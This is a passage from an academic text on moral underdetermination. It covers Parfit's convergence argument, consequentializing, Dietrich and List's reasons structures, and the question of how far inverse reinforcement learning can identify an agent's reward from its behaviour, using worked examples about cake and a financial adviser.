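The pairs of frameworks discussed so far were constructed to agree. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit instead argued that the best versions of three existing traditions agree, without using a formula to adjust any of them. He rejected consequentializing, arguing that "good relative to an agent" does not correspond to any ordinary idea of goodness. Baumann summarizes his argument in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018).

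Parfit's preferred Kantianism tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. His preferred consequentialism, a form of rule consequentialism, tells people to follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He argues that everyone has reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. If so, everyone could rationally will the principles that make things go best, and Parfit argues that no other principles pass the Kantian test. He adds that these are very probably also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the test in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Parfit concludes that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides", because their theories support the same principles.

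The premise about reasons is very demanding. Suppose that the best principle for rationing a scarce drug would let Ann's daughter die. Parfit's argument requires that Ann could rationally will this principle. If her reasons to save her daughter are decisive, she can't rationally will it, and his Kantianism no longer leads to rule consequentialism. Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya are among the critics of this premise. Other critics, from all three traditions, say that Parfit misrepresents their own tradition and achieves agreement only by favouring one of the others. Some of this criticism was to be expected, since Parfit openly looks for the best form of each theory rather than the most faithful one, but it leaves room to doubt that the traditions themselves agree.

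Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it covers only three theories and has little bearing on virtue ethics. In his third volume he tried, with partial success, to bring act-consequentialism, which he did not endorse, closer to the rest. The argument also depends on the details of his versions of the theories. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, the next chapter of his book, Baumann observes that it would probably fail if one of them took a different form, whereas a consequentializer could adjust the ranking. Parfit's case is narrower than the recipes, but in one way it is better evidence, because he developed each theory by answering objections to it. If rival theories can agree in this way, an observer can't assume that exact agreement occurs only between a theory and an artificial copy.

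### Are the copies any good?

Robert Nozick considered in 1974 whether a consequentialist could include absolute constraints on action, and dismissed the attempt as gimmicky. Philosophers of science have a similar complaint about mechanical recipes for rival theories. André Kukla's recipe turns any theory T into another on which T holds when somebody is observing and different laws hold when nobody is. Kukla himself calls such theories bizarre. Baumann thinks consequentialized theories are much more respectable. Amartya Sen and John Broome had independent reasons to use relative rankings and broad outcomes, which nobody invented to prove a point about underdetermination.

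Some consequentializers don't mind the charge. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when people are uncertain of the facts. He needs the copy to give the right verdicts, but he doesn't have to believe its explanation of them. Others want a theory they can accept because, like Philippa Foot, they find something compelling in the idea that it is always a mistake to prefer the worse of two outcomes.

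The Footian Procedure guarantees an exact copy of a deontological theory's verdicts, but it can rank outcomes implausibly, so consequentializers who want to believe the result, such as Portmore, avoid it. They ask separately which outcomes an agent ought to prefer and which acts are right, then revise both sets of judgements until they fit together. For example, Paula ought to prefer keeping her own promise because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Many deontologists agree with that, so the reason is hardly ad hoc. But this method doesn't guarantee an exact copy. Suppose a deontological theory tells a father to turn his daughter in to the police, although it seems that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. A consequentialist who trusts the judgement about what he ought to prefer has to reject the theory's verdict. It is therefore an open question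 how often a deontological theory has a consequentialist counterpart that is both exact and believable.

Hurley objects that even an exact copy may explain nothing. Someone could decide which acts are right, rank their outcomes to match, and then claim that the acts are right because their outcomes rank highest. The ranking would be an "explanatory fifth wheel". Baumann replies that consequentializers copy only to discover which verdicts they need, and that someone could have arrived at the same ranking independently. This would answer the complaint that nobody could *know* the ranking without first knowing which acts are right. But Hurley distinguishes that complaint from his own, which is that the ranking need not be what *makes* the acts right. To answer him, a consequentializer has to give a reason for the ranking that doesn't depend on which acts are wrong. Special responsibility might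 be one, although an opponent can say that the only reason Paula should prefer to keep her promise is that breaking it would be wrong. E. F. Carritt and Ross made much the same objection in the early twentieth century.

Christopher Howard makes the point with a more serious case, in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If killing the sixth is wrong, the obvious explanation is that he is a person whom you may not use as a mere means. Howard thinks that the consequentialist has to appeal instead to your preference for keeping your hands clean, which seems self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the preference could itself derive from the victim's value. Because you owe him respect, you ought to prefer not to use him, and the outcome in which you do therefore ranks lower. Portmore (2021) defends a theory of this sort, which he calls "Kantsequentialism",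 in *Consequentializing agent‐centered restrictions*. The reply is coherent, but it makes the consequentialist's explanation so similar to the Kantian's that one may wonder how much they still disagree about.

Mark Schroeder objects that he doesn't understand relative goodness. He knows what it is for an outcome to be good, or good for someone, but the outcome in which Paula keeps her promise may be neither. If "better relative to Paula" is just a technical term, nobody can find it intuitively compelling that she should do what is better relative to her. The usual answer is to define the term by what Paula ought to prefer. Dreier points out that it makes perfect sense for me to prefer the safety of my children and for you to prefer the safety of yours. I find this answer convincing as an account of what the term means, though it has a drawback.

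Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, notes that agent-relative rankings of outcomes sacrifice the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. Sachs adds that a deontologist can accept the same ranking, and agree that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer, without becoming a consequentialist.

Schroeder's objection matters less to someone observing an adviser than to someone choosing a moral theory. The observer can suppose that the adviser cares more about not lying than about preventing other people's lies, and can leave open whether any outcome is good relative to anyone.

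### Do equivalent theories really differ?

Louise concludes from consequentializing that everyone is now under the consequentialist umbrella, while Brown argues that if consequentialism can accommodate any verdict, it has become empty as a family of theories. Brown also has a good reply to Louise, which is that if you hire someone to paint your red house blue and they build a blue replica next door, your house is still red. Deontologizing makes both conclusions harder to believe, since by the same reasoning everyone would also be a Kantian, and deontology would be empty too.

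Baumann rejects both conclusions because they depend on viewing moral theories only as ways to produce verdicts. Theories also explain verdicts, and he argues that two theories can agree on every verdict but give explanations that can't both be true. He therefore reads consequentializing, deontologizing and Parfit's argument as cases of underdetermination, though he acknowledges that the philosophers who developed them had other purposes. His reading depends on the constructions working, and he leaves several technical questions open.

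Dreier offers the most serious alternative, that a deontological theory and its consequentialist copy are the same view in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He argues that people have no firm idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of an outcome they should choose. If so, "the outcome is better" adds nothing to "you ought to do it", and a consequentialist who says the outcome is better has not offered a rival explanation of why you ought to do it. The two theories agree about what matters, which is the features of the situation that count towards the verdict.

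Portmore answers that moral theories are supposed to specify what makes acts right, and theories with identical verdicts can disagree about that. Dietrich and List similarly reply that moral reasons matter as well as verdicts. Both replies describe the difference that Dreier denies, so they won't persuade him by themselves. An example from S. Andrew Schroeder gives them more substance. Frances Kamm bases constraints on the inviolability of persons, a status that no action can change, even one that violates a person. A consequentialized version of her theory would assign disvalue to violations, which do depend on what people do. In Kamm's theory, a fact about the person explains the constraints, while in the consequentialized version the explanation is a fact about the outcome.

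Dreier could reply that two descriptions which pick out the same acts in every possible world probably describe the same property. Baumann answers that explanation, unlike matching, has a direction, so even if an act respects persons exactly when its outcome ranks highest, we can still ask which of these facts makes the act right. Dreier can then consequentialize the explanation too, and say that disrespecting a person is part of what makes the outcome bad. The dispute now depends on whether "bad outcome" means anything more than "not to be chosen", and Dreier presents his view on that as a suspicion or a hunch.

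An example from Frank Jackson counts against the hunch. Wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, dreadful things if you raise only the left, and acceptable things otherwise. You can raise both, but if you raise the left, you won't in fact raise the right. Some philosophers say you ought not to raise your left arm, because dreadful things would follow. Others say you ought to, because raising both is the best thing you can do and includes raising the left. The two sides agree about how good every outcome is but disagree about what you ought to do. As Shyam Nair argues, it would be uncharitable to insist that one side secretly ranks the outcomes differently.

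Deontologizing raises a further problem for Dreier. Consequentialized theories use such a broad notion of an outcome that a deontologist might reasonably accept them without much concern. But a Kantianized utilitarianism combines an ordinary Kantian explanation with ordinary utilitarian verdicts. Dreier has no objection to deontologizing, so he has to say that this theory and Bentham's are the same view, which is much harder to accept than the equivalence of two temperature scales.

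A difference in reasons can also affect how people change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with a believer who reaches the same verdicts but thinks that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to maximize happiness. If the believer became convinced that God wills people to torture children for fun, she would have to concede that doing so is right, while the utilitarian would not. Dreier can say that she would then hold a new theory, and that the old one never differed from utilitarianism. But predicting what she would do after such a change of mind would require knowing her reasons beforehand.

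## Which moral differences can show in verdicts

Frameworks differ in more than whether they are consequentialist. An adviser might apply the same standards everywhere or change them depending on who is present, and might care about a single thing or weigh several. Even an observer who had all of an adviser's verdicts could detect only some of these differences. Dietrich and List work out which of six attributes such an observer could detect.

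### From reasons to verdicts

As before, [K] is the set of options available in a situation K, and R(K) is the set of permissible ones. Some properties of options depend on the situation. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu, so being vegetarian is an *option property*. Being the most calorific dish is a *relational property*, because a dish can have it on one menu but not on another. Offering at least two dishes is a *context property*, because it belongs to the menu and not to any dish.

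A *reasons structure* has two parts. The function N assigns to each situation the set of properties that matter there, and the *weighing relation*, written ⊵, compares sets of properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K, then

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

An option is permissible if and only if its relevant properties outweigh, or tie with, those of every available option. For the act-based adviser, the only relevant property is being a lie, and having no relevant properties outweighs having that one. Telling the truth and staying silent both have none, so they are permissible and lying is not. For the outcome-based adviser, fewer false beliefs outweigh more, so if the client would draw the wrong conclusion from silence, only telling the truth is permissible.

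### Politeness and cake

Many theories could do without this apparatus, because a ranking of the options would yield the same verdicts. Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show that some theories could not. A dinner guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest, which would be greedy. If the tray holds a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If it holds only the medium and the small piece, the medium one is now the biggest, so only the small one is permissible:

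R({big, medium, small}) = {medium, small}
R({medium, small}) = {small}

No single ranking of the pieces can produce these verdicts. The medium and small pieces are both permissible on the tray of three, so each must rank at least as high as the other, which means they tie. But only the small piece is permissible on the tray of two, so it must rank above the medium one. A reasons structure can produce both verdicts, because it can count the relational property "being the biggest piece on offer" against whichever piece has it.

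Dietrich and List adapt a 1971 theorem of Marcel Richter's that gives the exact condition under which a ranking of options can fit the verdicts. Suppose option A is available in a situation and, for every option B available there, A is permissible in some situation where B is also available. Then A must be permissible in the original situation too. The verdicts on the medium piece violate this condition. It was permissible on the tray of three, where the small piece was also available, so it should be permissible on the tray of two, but it isn't. Meeting the condition guarantees only that some pairwise comparison of options fits the verdicts. The verdicts have to meet stronger conditions for the comparison to be transitive, as "better than" is usually taken to be.

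### Theories that resist consequentializing

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, finds that familiar moral theories pose the same problem for consequentialists as Sen's seemingly trivial example of the guest. He counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete, transitive ranking of possible worlds fits its verdicts. He proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions. *Agent neutrality* requires that people with the same alternatives get the same verdicts. *No moral dilemmas* requires that at least one alternative is permissible in every choice. *Dominance* requires that if x is permissible and y is impermissible in one choice, y is impermissible in every choice where x is also available.

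Satisficing, the view that people may choose less than the best if it is good enough, violates dominance, as politeness about cake does. Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 percent of the greatest total well-being available. If the available worlds contain 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being, the threshold is 96, so the world with 100 is permissible and the one with 80 is not. If a world with 60 replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the world with 80 becomes permissible even though the one with 100 is still available.

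Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism permits an act if it maximizes either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent. This allows people to sacrifice themselves even when the sacrifice does no good overall, but it conflicts with dominance. Absolute prohibitions can conflict with the condition on dilemmas, since someone may be unable to avoid violating some right. A ban on violating rights oneself, even to prevent more violations by others, conflicts with agent neutrality.

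Consequentializers usually answer the last of these cases by giving each agent a separate ranking, as in the example of Paula and Robert. Brown replies that nothing then fixes how the rankings compare with one another. Adding 100 to every figure in Robert's ranking changes no verdict, because he only compares figures within it. So if one combined ranking fits, many do, and there is no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize. Brown raises the same objection to making value relative to the set of alternatives, which would otherwise accommodate satisficing. The objection is fair against talk of "the good", but it matters little to an observer, who needs only Paula's ranking to predict her verdicts.

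A more serious difficulty is that Brown lets the same possible world appear among different people's alternatives, which he admits is unrealistic. If the worlds open to one person were never open to another, agent neutrality would rule nothing out. Dominance seems vulnerable in the same way, because the other pieces on the tray are also part of the world. A world in which the guest takes the medium piece from a tray of three differs from one in which the guest takes it from a tray of two. Limits on consequentializing therefore depend on treating an option as the same across situations.

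### Describing each option by its whole context

Without that assumption, any verdicts at all fit a ranking. Dietrich and List give the construction. Replace each option x with the pair ⟨x, K⟩, meaning "x, chosen in situation K". The two trays of cake now contain five different options, because "medium, from the tray of three" and "medium, from the tray of two" are no longer the same thing. Then rank the permissible options in each situation level with one another and above the impermissible ones:

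- From the tray of three, medium and small tie, and both rank above big.
- From the tray of two, small ranks above medium.

These rankings can't conflict, because no option appears in both. The same procedure works for honesty, quonesty or random verdicts. But a ranking built this way only repeats the verdicts. If the host brings out a tray with one big and one medium piece, the ranking doesn't imply which one the guest may take, whereas anyone who understands the rule about the biggest piece knows the answer.

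Some redescription is reasonable. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite. Politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit, so a realistic model has to describe the alternatives more finely. The broad outcomes that consequentializers use, such as "that I lie now", also include part of the context. The dispute is about how much to include. Portmore claimed only that *plausible* theories can be consequentialized, but Dietrich and List aren't persuaded that Sen's rule is implausible. Letting consequentialists care about properties that refer to the agent, as Portmore and Dreier do, doesn't help with the cake example, because whether a piece is the biggest depends on what else is on the tray, whoever is choosing. If consequentialists could also care about every property that depends on the context, any theory with a reasons structure might count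 as consequentialist.

### Six attributes

Dietrich and List ask the same question about five other attributes. They assume a fixed list of *admissible* properties, the ones that could count as reasons at all, and their answers cover only verdicts that a reasons structure using that list can produce.

| Attribute | What it requires | Can all such verdicts be recast this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Only option properties ever matter | No, unless one redescribes the options |
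| Universalist | The same properties matter in every situation | Yes, but context-related properties may have to matter |
| Agent-neutral (in what matters) | The relevant properties don't vary with the agent | Yes, but they may have to refer to the agent |
| Agent-neutral (in the properties themselves) | No relevant property refers to the agent | No |
| Monistic | Each option has exactly one relevant property | No, unless one can combine properties freely |
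| Teleological | The weighing relation is transitive, and every set of properties ties with itself | No, though perhaps most plausible theories can |
| Atomistic | Adding the same properties to both sides never changes a comparison | No, unless one can combine properties freely |

Politeness could still technically be given a consequentialist treatment by counting bigness against a piece on the tray of three and "mediumness" against it on the tray of two, since size is an option property. Dietrich and List exclude such gerrymandering by assuming that the list of admissible properties is too limited to allow it.

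The result about universalism is the most surprising. Even a complete set of verdicts couldn't distinguish a standard that lapses from a standard with a built-in exception, and this matters for judging character. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) applies a similar model to what people actually choose. One of its characters, Weak-willed William, politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind from a basket, unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. The smell of chocolate makes him lose his inhibitions, and he takes the largest fruit he can. On this account, politeness stops mattering to him when there is chocolate. But his choices would be the same if size, politeness and the presence of chocolate always mattered to him, and size took precedence over politeness whenever there was chocolate. Likewise, an adviser who lies only when the commission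 is large may be losing sight of honesty under temptation, or may have a settled principle that honesty gives way to large sums.

Agent-neutrality needs two rows because philosophers use the term in two senses. Ethical egoism can be stated so that it is neutral in either one. The first version says that Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's matters when Bob is choosing. What matters then varies with the agent, but neither property is defined by reference to whoever is choosing. The second version says that the agent's own welfare matters, whoever the agent is. The same property then matters for everyone, but it is defined by reference to the agent. No version of egoism is neutral in both senses, because a framework that was would give Ann and Bob the same verdicts on the same options, and egoism does not. We can therefore tell from verdicts that the agent's identity makes a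 difference, but not where in the framework the difference arises.

Teleological theories rank options by something that behaves like betterness. Such a ranking can fit even verdicts that seem cyclic, as in a case that Dietrich and List consider, inspired by Larry Temkin. One can cure a young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare. Many people would help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but would save the one life rather than spare billions a slight impairment. To fit these verdicts, one can add a relational property, disrespect, which helping the billions has only when saving the life is also possible. If any option without this property outweighs any option with it, and welfare decides all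 other comparisons, the weighing relation is transitive and all three verdicts follow.

This solution requires disrespect to be on the list. Dietrich and List also give an abstract example of verdicts that can't be made transitive with option properties alone. In a version about the adviser, lying is impermissible whenever the adviser could tell the truth, and everything else is always permissible. Silence then ties with truth, and it ties with lying when the truth isn't an option, but truth outweighs lying. Adding the relational property "lying when one could have told the truth" to the list removes the intransitivity. But no addition will help with a theory on which murder is impermissible even when it is the only option, because murder's properties would then have to fail to tie with themselves.

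Whether a theory counts as monist or atomist depends even more on the list. In the Temkin example, welfare and disrespect are separate considerations. Someone who wanted only one could define a single property, "producing 15,000 units of welfare disrespectfully", and rank it below the others. The same device can make a holistic theory atomistic. In a holistic theory, a property can count in favour of an act in one combination and against it in another. In Jonathan Dancy's example, breaking the law is usually a reason against an act, but can be a reason for it when one is protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Treating "breaking an intrusive law in protest" as a single property hides this interaction without changing any verdict. A pluralist would reasonably object that combining properties in this way writes several values as one without showing that there is only one.

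Dietrich and List also show that if an option is permissible whenever nothing outweighs it, one can replace every case of incomparability with a tie and keep all the verdicts. An adviser who thinks that candour and loyalty can't be compared may therefore give the same verdicts as one who thinks them equally weighty. But the replacement can make the weighing intransitive. Suppose that a tactful disclosure is better than a blunt one, but neither is comparable with silence. After the replacement, silence ties with both disclosures, although one outweighs the other. An observer who was sure that the adviser's weighing was complete and transitive could rule out this pattern.

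### Which properties may count

In the extreme case, the list includes every property of the form "being option x in situation K". Each such property belongs to one option in one situation, so a reasons structure can produce any set of verdicts. This is the trivial redescription applied to properties instead of options. Verdicts constrain frameworks only after the observer has decided which properties may count as reasons.

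Suppose the quonest adviser thinks it right to lie to clients with more than $2 million, and the observer's list of properties contains only "is a lie" and "leaves someone with a false belief". A consultation with a $1 million client and one with a $3 million client can then offer options with exactly the same listed properties. Any reasons structure built from the list must give the same verdicts in both, but the quonest adviser's verdicts differ. The observer has to conclude either that the adviser has no framework of this kind or that the list is too short. Adding "the client has more than $2 million" solves the problem, but it also makes quonesty a candidate for every honest adviser. If the list contains only properties of the statement itself, the observer will never find an outcome-based or approval-based adviser, whatever the adviser does.

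Dietrich and List suggest restricting the list to properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. Naturalness, which Lewis invoked against Kripke's sceptic, would exclude most gerrymandered properties. But the restriction would still admit a client's wealth, which is simple and salient, and which is what a quonest adviser cares about. It would also be a mistake to admit only morally respectable properties, since the observer wants to know what moves the adviser, respectable or not.

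In their work on choice, Dietrich and List treat the list as an auxiliary hypothesis, of the kind Duhem thought every experiment relies on. They compare it to a statistician's choice of variables for a regression, which can include many variables but not unreasonably many. Someone explaining which yoghurts people buy can leave out whether the label has an even number of letters. They add that ordinary choice theorists rely on a similar hypothesis whenever they specify the options, and seldom admit it. This is a good answer to the charge that their method is unusually arbitrary, but it doesn't show that any particular list is right.

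Dietrich and List also propose choosing between rival reasons structures by parsimony, but this criterion is limited because, as they acknowledge, two kinds of parsimony can conflict. If politeness stops mattering to William when there is chocolate, fewer properties matter to him in each situation. If he has a settled principle, more properties matter, but they are the same in every situation.

A better test is whether the list helps to predict verdicts in situations that were not used to choose it. The rule about the biggest piece does this for new trays of cake, but the trivial construction never does. An observer could start with the properties that people ordinarily recognise as reasons, and add another when two cases that seem alike get different verdicts. These corrections may come late, because an observer who began without the client's wealth on the list would have no reason to add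 it until a client with more than $2 million appeared.

### When the observer sees only acts

All of these results assume that the observer knows the whole set of permissible options. But when a dinner guest takes one piece of cake, an observer can't tell from that choice which other pieces would also have been permissible.

Suppose a polite guest takes the small piece from both trays. A ranking that puts small above medium and medium above big fits these choices, so the guest could just have a small appetite. Now suppose the guest takes the medium piece from the tray of three and the small piece from the tray of two. No ranking fits if the observer assumes that each choice was the only permissible one. But if the observer assumes only that each choice was permissible, a ranking on which all the pieces tie fits.

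That ranking would also fit any other choices. A framework on which everything is permissible is consequentialist, universalist and agent-neutral, and no act could count against it. The limits proved by Brown and by Dietrich and List apply to verdicts. An observer who sees only acts will never find a case where they apply without also assuming something about how the agent chooses among permissible options.

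An observer who assumes that each act was the only permissible one will mistake permissions for duties. In Brown's satisficing example, someone who takes the world worth 120 in one situation and the world worth 100 in the other will look like a maximizer, although the worlds worth 100 and 80, respectively, would also have been permissible. The observer could instead assume that agents choose at random among permissible options. If truth and silence were both permissible, an adviser choosing at random between them would tell the truth in all twenty consultations about once in a million times, so the observer would conclude that the adviser thinks silence is wrong. But people don't choose at random, and an adviser who thinks silence is permissible but enjoys being frank would produce the same record.

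## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

An observer who sees only acts has to assume something about how the agent chooses. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, usually assumes that the agent acts to collect as much of some numerical reward as it can. Researchers have worked out how much an observer could then learn about that reward from an unlimited record of conduct.

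### The inverse problem

A model of this kind has *states*, which are the situations that can arise, and *actions*, which are the options in each. *Transitions* give the probability T(s'|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s'. A *reward function* gives a score to states, actions or transitions. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent's total is

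R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ...

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, that the agent takes in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total.

In a small version of the adviser example, a client asks a question and the adviser either tells the truth or lies. The next state is "client informed" or "client deceived", and one step later a new client arrives with a question. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one.

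Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward given a policy and the transitions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a description of past conduct is enough to imitate an agent in familiar circumstances, but that predicting what it will do when circumstances change requires knowing its reward.

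Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 which rewards make a given policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates their theorem. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. (A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there by following the policy.) Each comparison is a linear inequality, and infinitely many rewards can satisfy them all. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy is then equally good. If a reward satisfies them, so does double that reward, and if two rewards do, so does their average.

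If the reward can also depend on the action, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent was seen to do in each state and 0 to every other action. Like the trivial construction that ranks "x, chosen in situation K", this method fits every policy without explaining any of them.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed actions beat their alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for rewards that are zero in most states. The rule is sensible, but the preference for wide margins and many zeros comes from the observer, not the agent's conduct.

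### Moving a charge from the act to the outcome

Nobody would seriously propose that the adviser values nothing. *Potential shaping* produces more respectable rivals. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s'. Over a whole history, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

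The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

Suppose Reward A gives the adviser −1 for the act of lying and 0 for anything else, which makes it an act-based value. Let Φ be 1/0.9 (about 1.11) in the state "client deceived" and 0 elsewhere. Entering that state adds 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 1 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts about 1.11.

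| What happens | Reward A | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser lies and deceives the client | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The adviser lies but the client isn't fooled | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The adviser tells the truth and the client understands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The adviser tells the truth and the client misunderstands | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A deceived client leaves | 0 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

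The shaped reward does not penalize the act of telling a successful lie. The penalty of −1.11 comes one step later, when the deceived client leaves, and discounted to the moment of the lie it is 0.9 × −1.11 ≈ −1. If all lies deceive and nothing else does, the shaped reward looks like an outcome-based value, since it penalizes the adviser only for deceived clients. But the adviser behaves exactly as under Reward A.

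In the row where a client misunderstands a true statement, the shaped reward gives the adviser 1 because the client was deceived through no fault of the adviser's. This cancels the later penalty. A plain outcome reward only subtracts 1.11 whenever a deceived client leaves, with nothing to offset it.

The difference can affect conduct. Suppose the adviser can answer truthfully in jargon, which misleads 40 percent of clients, or explain everything plainly, which misleads nobody but carries an effort penalty of 0.2. Under Reward A, jargon carries no penalty, so the adviser uses it. The adviser also uses jargon under the shaped reward, because each misunderstanding carries a net penalty of zero. Under the plain outcome reward, jargon carries an expected penalty of 0.4, so the adviser explains everything plainly. An observer can therefore distinguish Reward A from the plain outcome reward by finding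 a case in which clients misunderstand the truth, which makes this finite-record underdetermination. With the discount factor fixed, no such case distinguishes Reward A from the shaped reward.

However, the shaped reward does not represent concern for clients very convincingly. Suppose a deceived client stays for several steps and the adviser could correct the mistake. The shaped reward subtracts about 0.11 for every step the false belief lasts and 1.11 when it ends. The discounted total is 1.11 however long the belief lasts, so the adviser gains nothing by correcting it, whereas someone who really minded false beliefs would want to correct it.

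### What one environment reveals

A perfectly rational adviser with Reward A would never lie, whether the penalty for lying were 1 or 100. Researchers can learn more from a *noisily rational* agent, which usually takes the better option but sometimes doesn't. In the standard model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of noise. An adviser with Reward A and λ = 0.25 lies to about 2 percent of clients. With half the penalty, it would lie to about 12 percent, so researchers can infer from the frequency of lies how strongly the adviser is against lying.

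Two disciplines developed this model separately and explain the noise differently. According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, economists attribute it to passing influences on the agent that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers suppose that the agent gains something from varying its choices. Kang proves that the two accounts imply identical data when their assumptions about the size of the noise match, so even unlimited observation wouldn't show whether the adviser's occasional lies came from bad moods or from a taste for variety.

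Now suppose the observer has watched for so long that the policy π and the transitions are known exactly. Rearranging the model gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

where V(s) is the value of state s to the agent, and E[V(s')] is the average value of the states that action a leads to. The observer knows the first term on the right. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function at all, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. Any two rewards that fit therefore differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state, and by nothing else. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with establishing this in 2002 for economic models of choice.

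Cao and colleagues also give a simple way to count what the policy leaves undetermined. With 32 states and three options in each, the reward consists of 96 numbers. The policy supplies only 64, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 32 numbers free, one for each state.

If the observer sets V to zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which scores each act without regard to the future. Any noisily rational agent can therefore be described as caring only about its acts, even if it really cares only about outcomes. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly do this, because they treat the agent as short-sighted. Often no reward that depends only on states fits the same behavior, because every difference in how often the agent takes two actions would have to come from where they lead. With 32 states and three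 actions, this imposes 64 conditions on 32 free numbers, which usually can't all be met.

Researchers who want a single answer have to add an assumption. Economists usually assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. In a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines, for example, the modeller specifies the payoff of replacement in advance. Kang proves that fixing the reward for one such action in every state determines the whole reward. Kang also describes adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method that can separate the reward from the shaping term if the reward depends only on the state. The method also requires other conditions, including deterministic transitions, and the ambiguity returns if any of them fails.

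These assumptions can determine the moral conclusion in advance. If every lie deceives and no truth does, Reward A and the plain outcome reward produce the same conduct. An economist might assume that telling the truth and moving on to the next client both have a reward of zero, in which case only Reward A fits. A machine learning researcher who assumes that reward depends only on the state will instead find that "client deceived" is worse than "client informed" by 1.11. The economist concludes that the adviser objects to lying, while the researcher concludes from the same data that the adviser objects to false beliefs.

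Kang calls the economists' assumption a normalization because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is reasonable for describing conduct in one environment, but misleading as a guide to the adviser's values or to what the adviser would do if lies stopped deceiving people.

### What more settings add

Suppose the observer also watches the adviser with clients who already know the facts from an independent report, so lies never deceive them. Under Reward A, the adviser still lies to about 2 percent of them. Under the plain outcome reward, lying and telling the truth are now equally good, so the adviser lies half the time. Data from this second setting can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no amount of data from the first setting could do.

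Cao and colleagues generalize this. Suppose two noisily rational agents have the same reward but different transitions or discount factors. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of that agent's V, and the two expressions must agree for every state and action. With 32 states and three actions, this gives 96 equations in 64 unknowns, which are the values of V for each agent in each state. If the settings differ enough, the equations fix the reward up to a constant. Observed choices can't determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never affects a choice.

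Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test of whether two settings differ enough. They arrange the transitions and discount factors of both settings in a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent columns. Settings with n states differ enough if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. A similar test works for three or more agents. In 100 randomly generated pairs of settings with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Real environments meet this condition less reliably. Small errors in estimating the transitions can also change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter test for estimated transitions.

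#### When the reward depends on what happens next

These theorems assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Within one environment, this loses no generality, because an observer can average the reward over the possible next states. Across several environments the assumption matters, because that average can change. The shaped reward in the table depends on the whole transition, since it subtracts 1 for a lie that fails and nothing for a lie that works. When clients have read the report, every lie fails, so the shaped reward subtracts 1 for each lie, as Reward A does. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a shaped reward of this sort has the same optimal policies as the original in every environment. An observer therefore cannot tell which of the two rewards the adviser has by changing the transitions.

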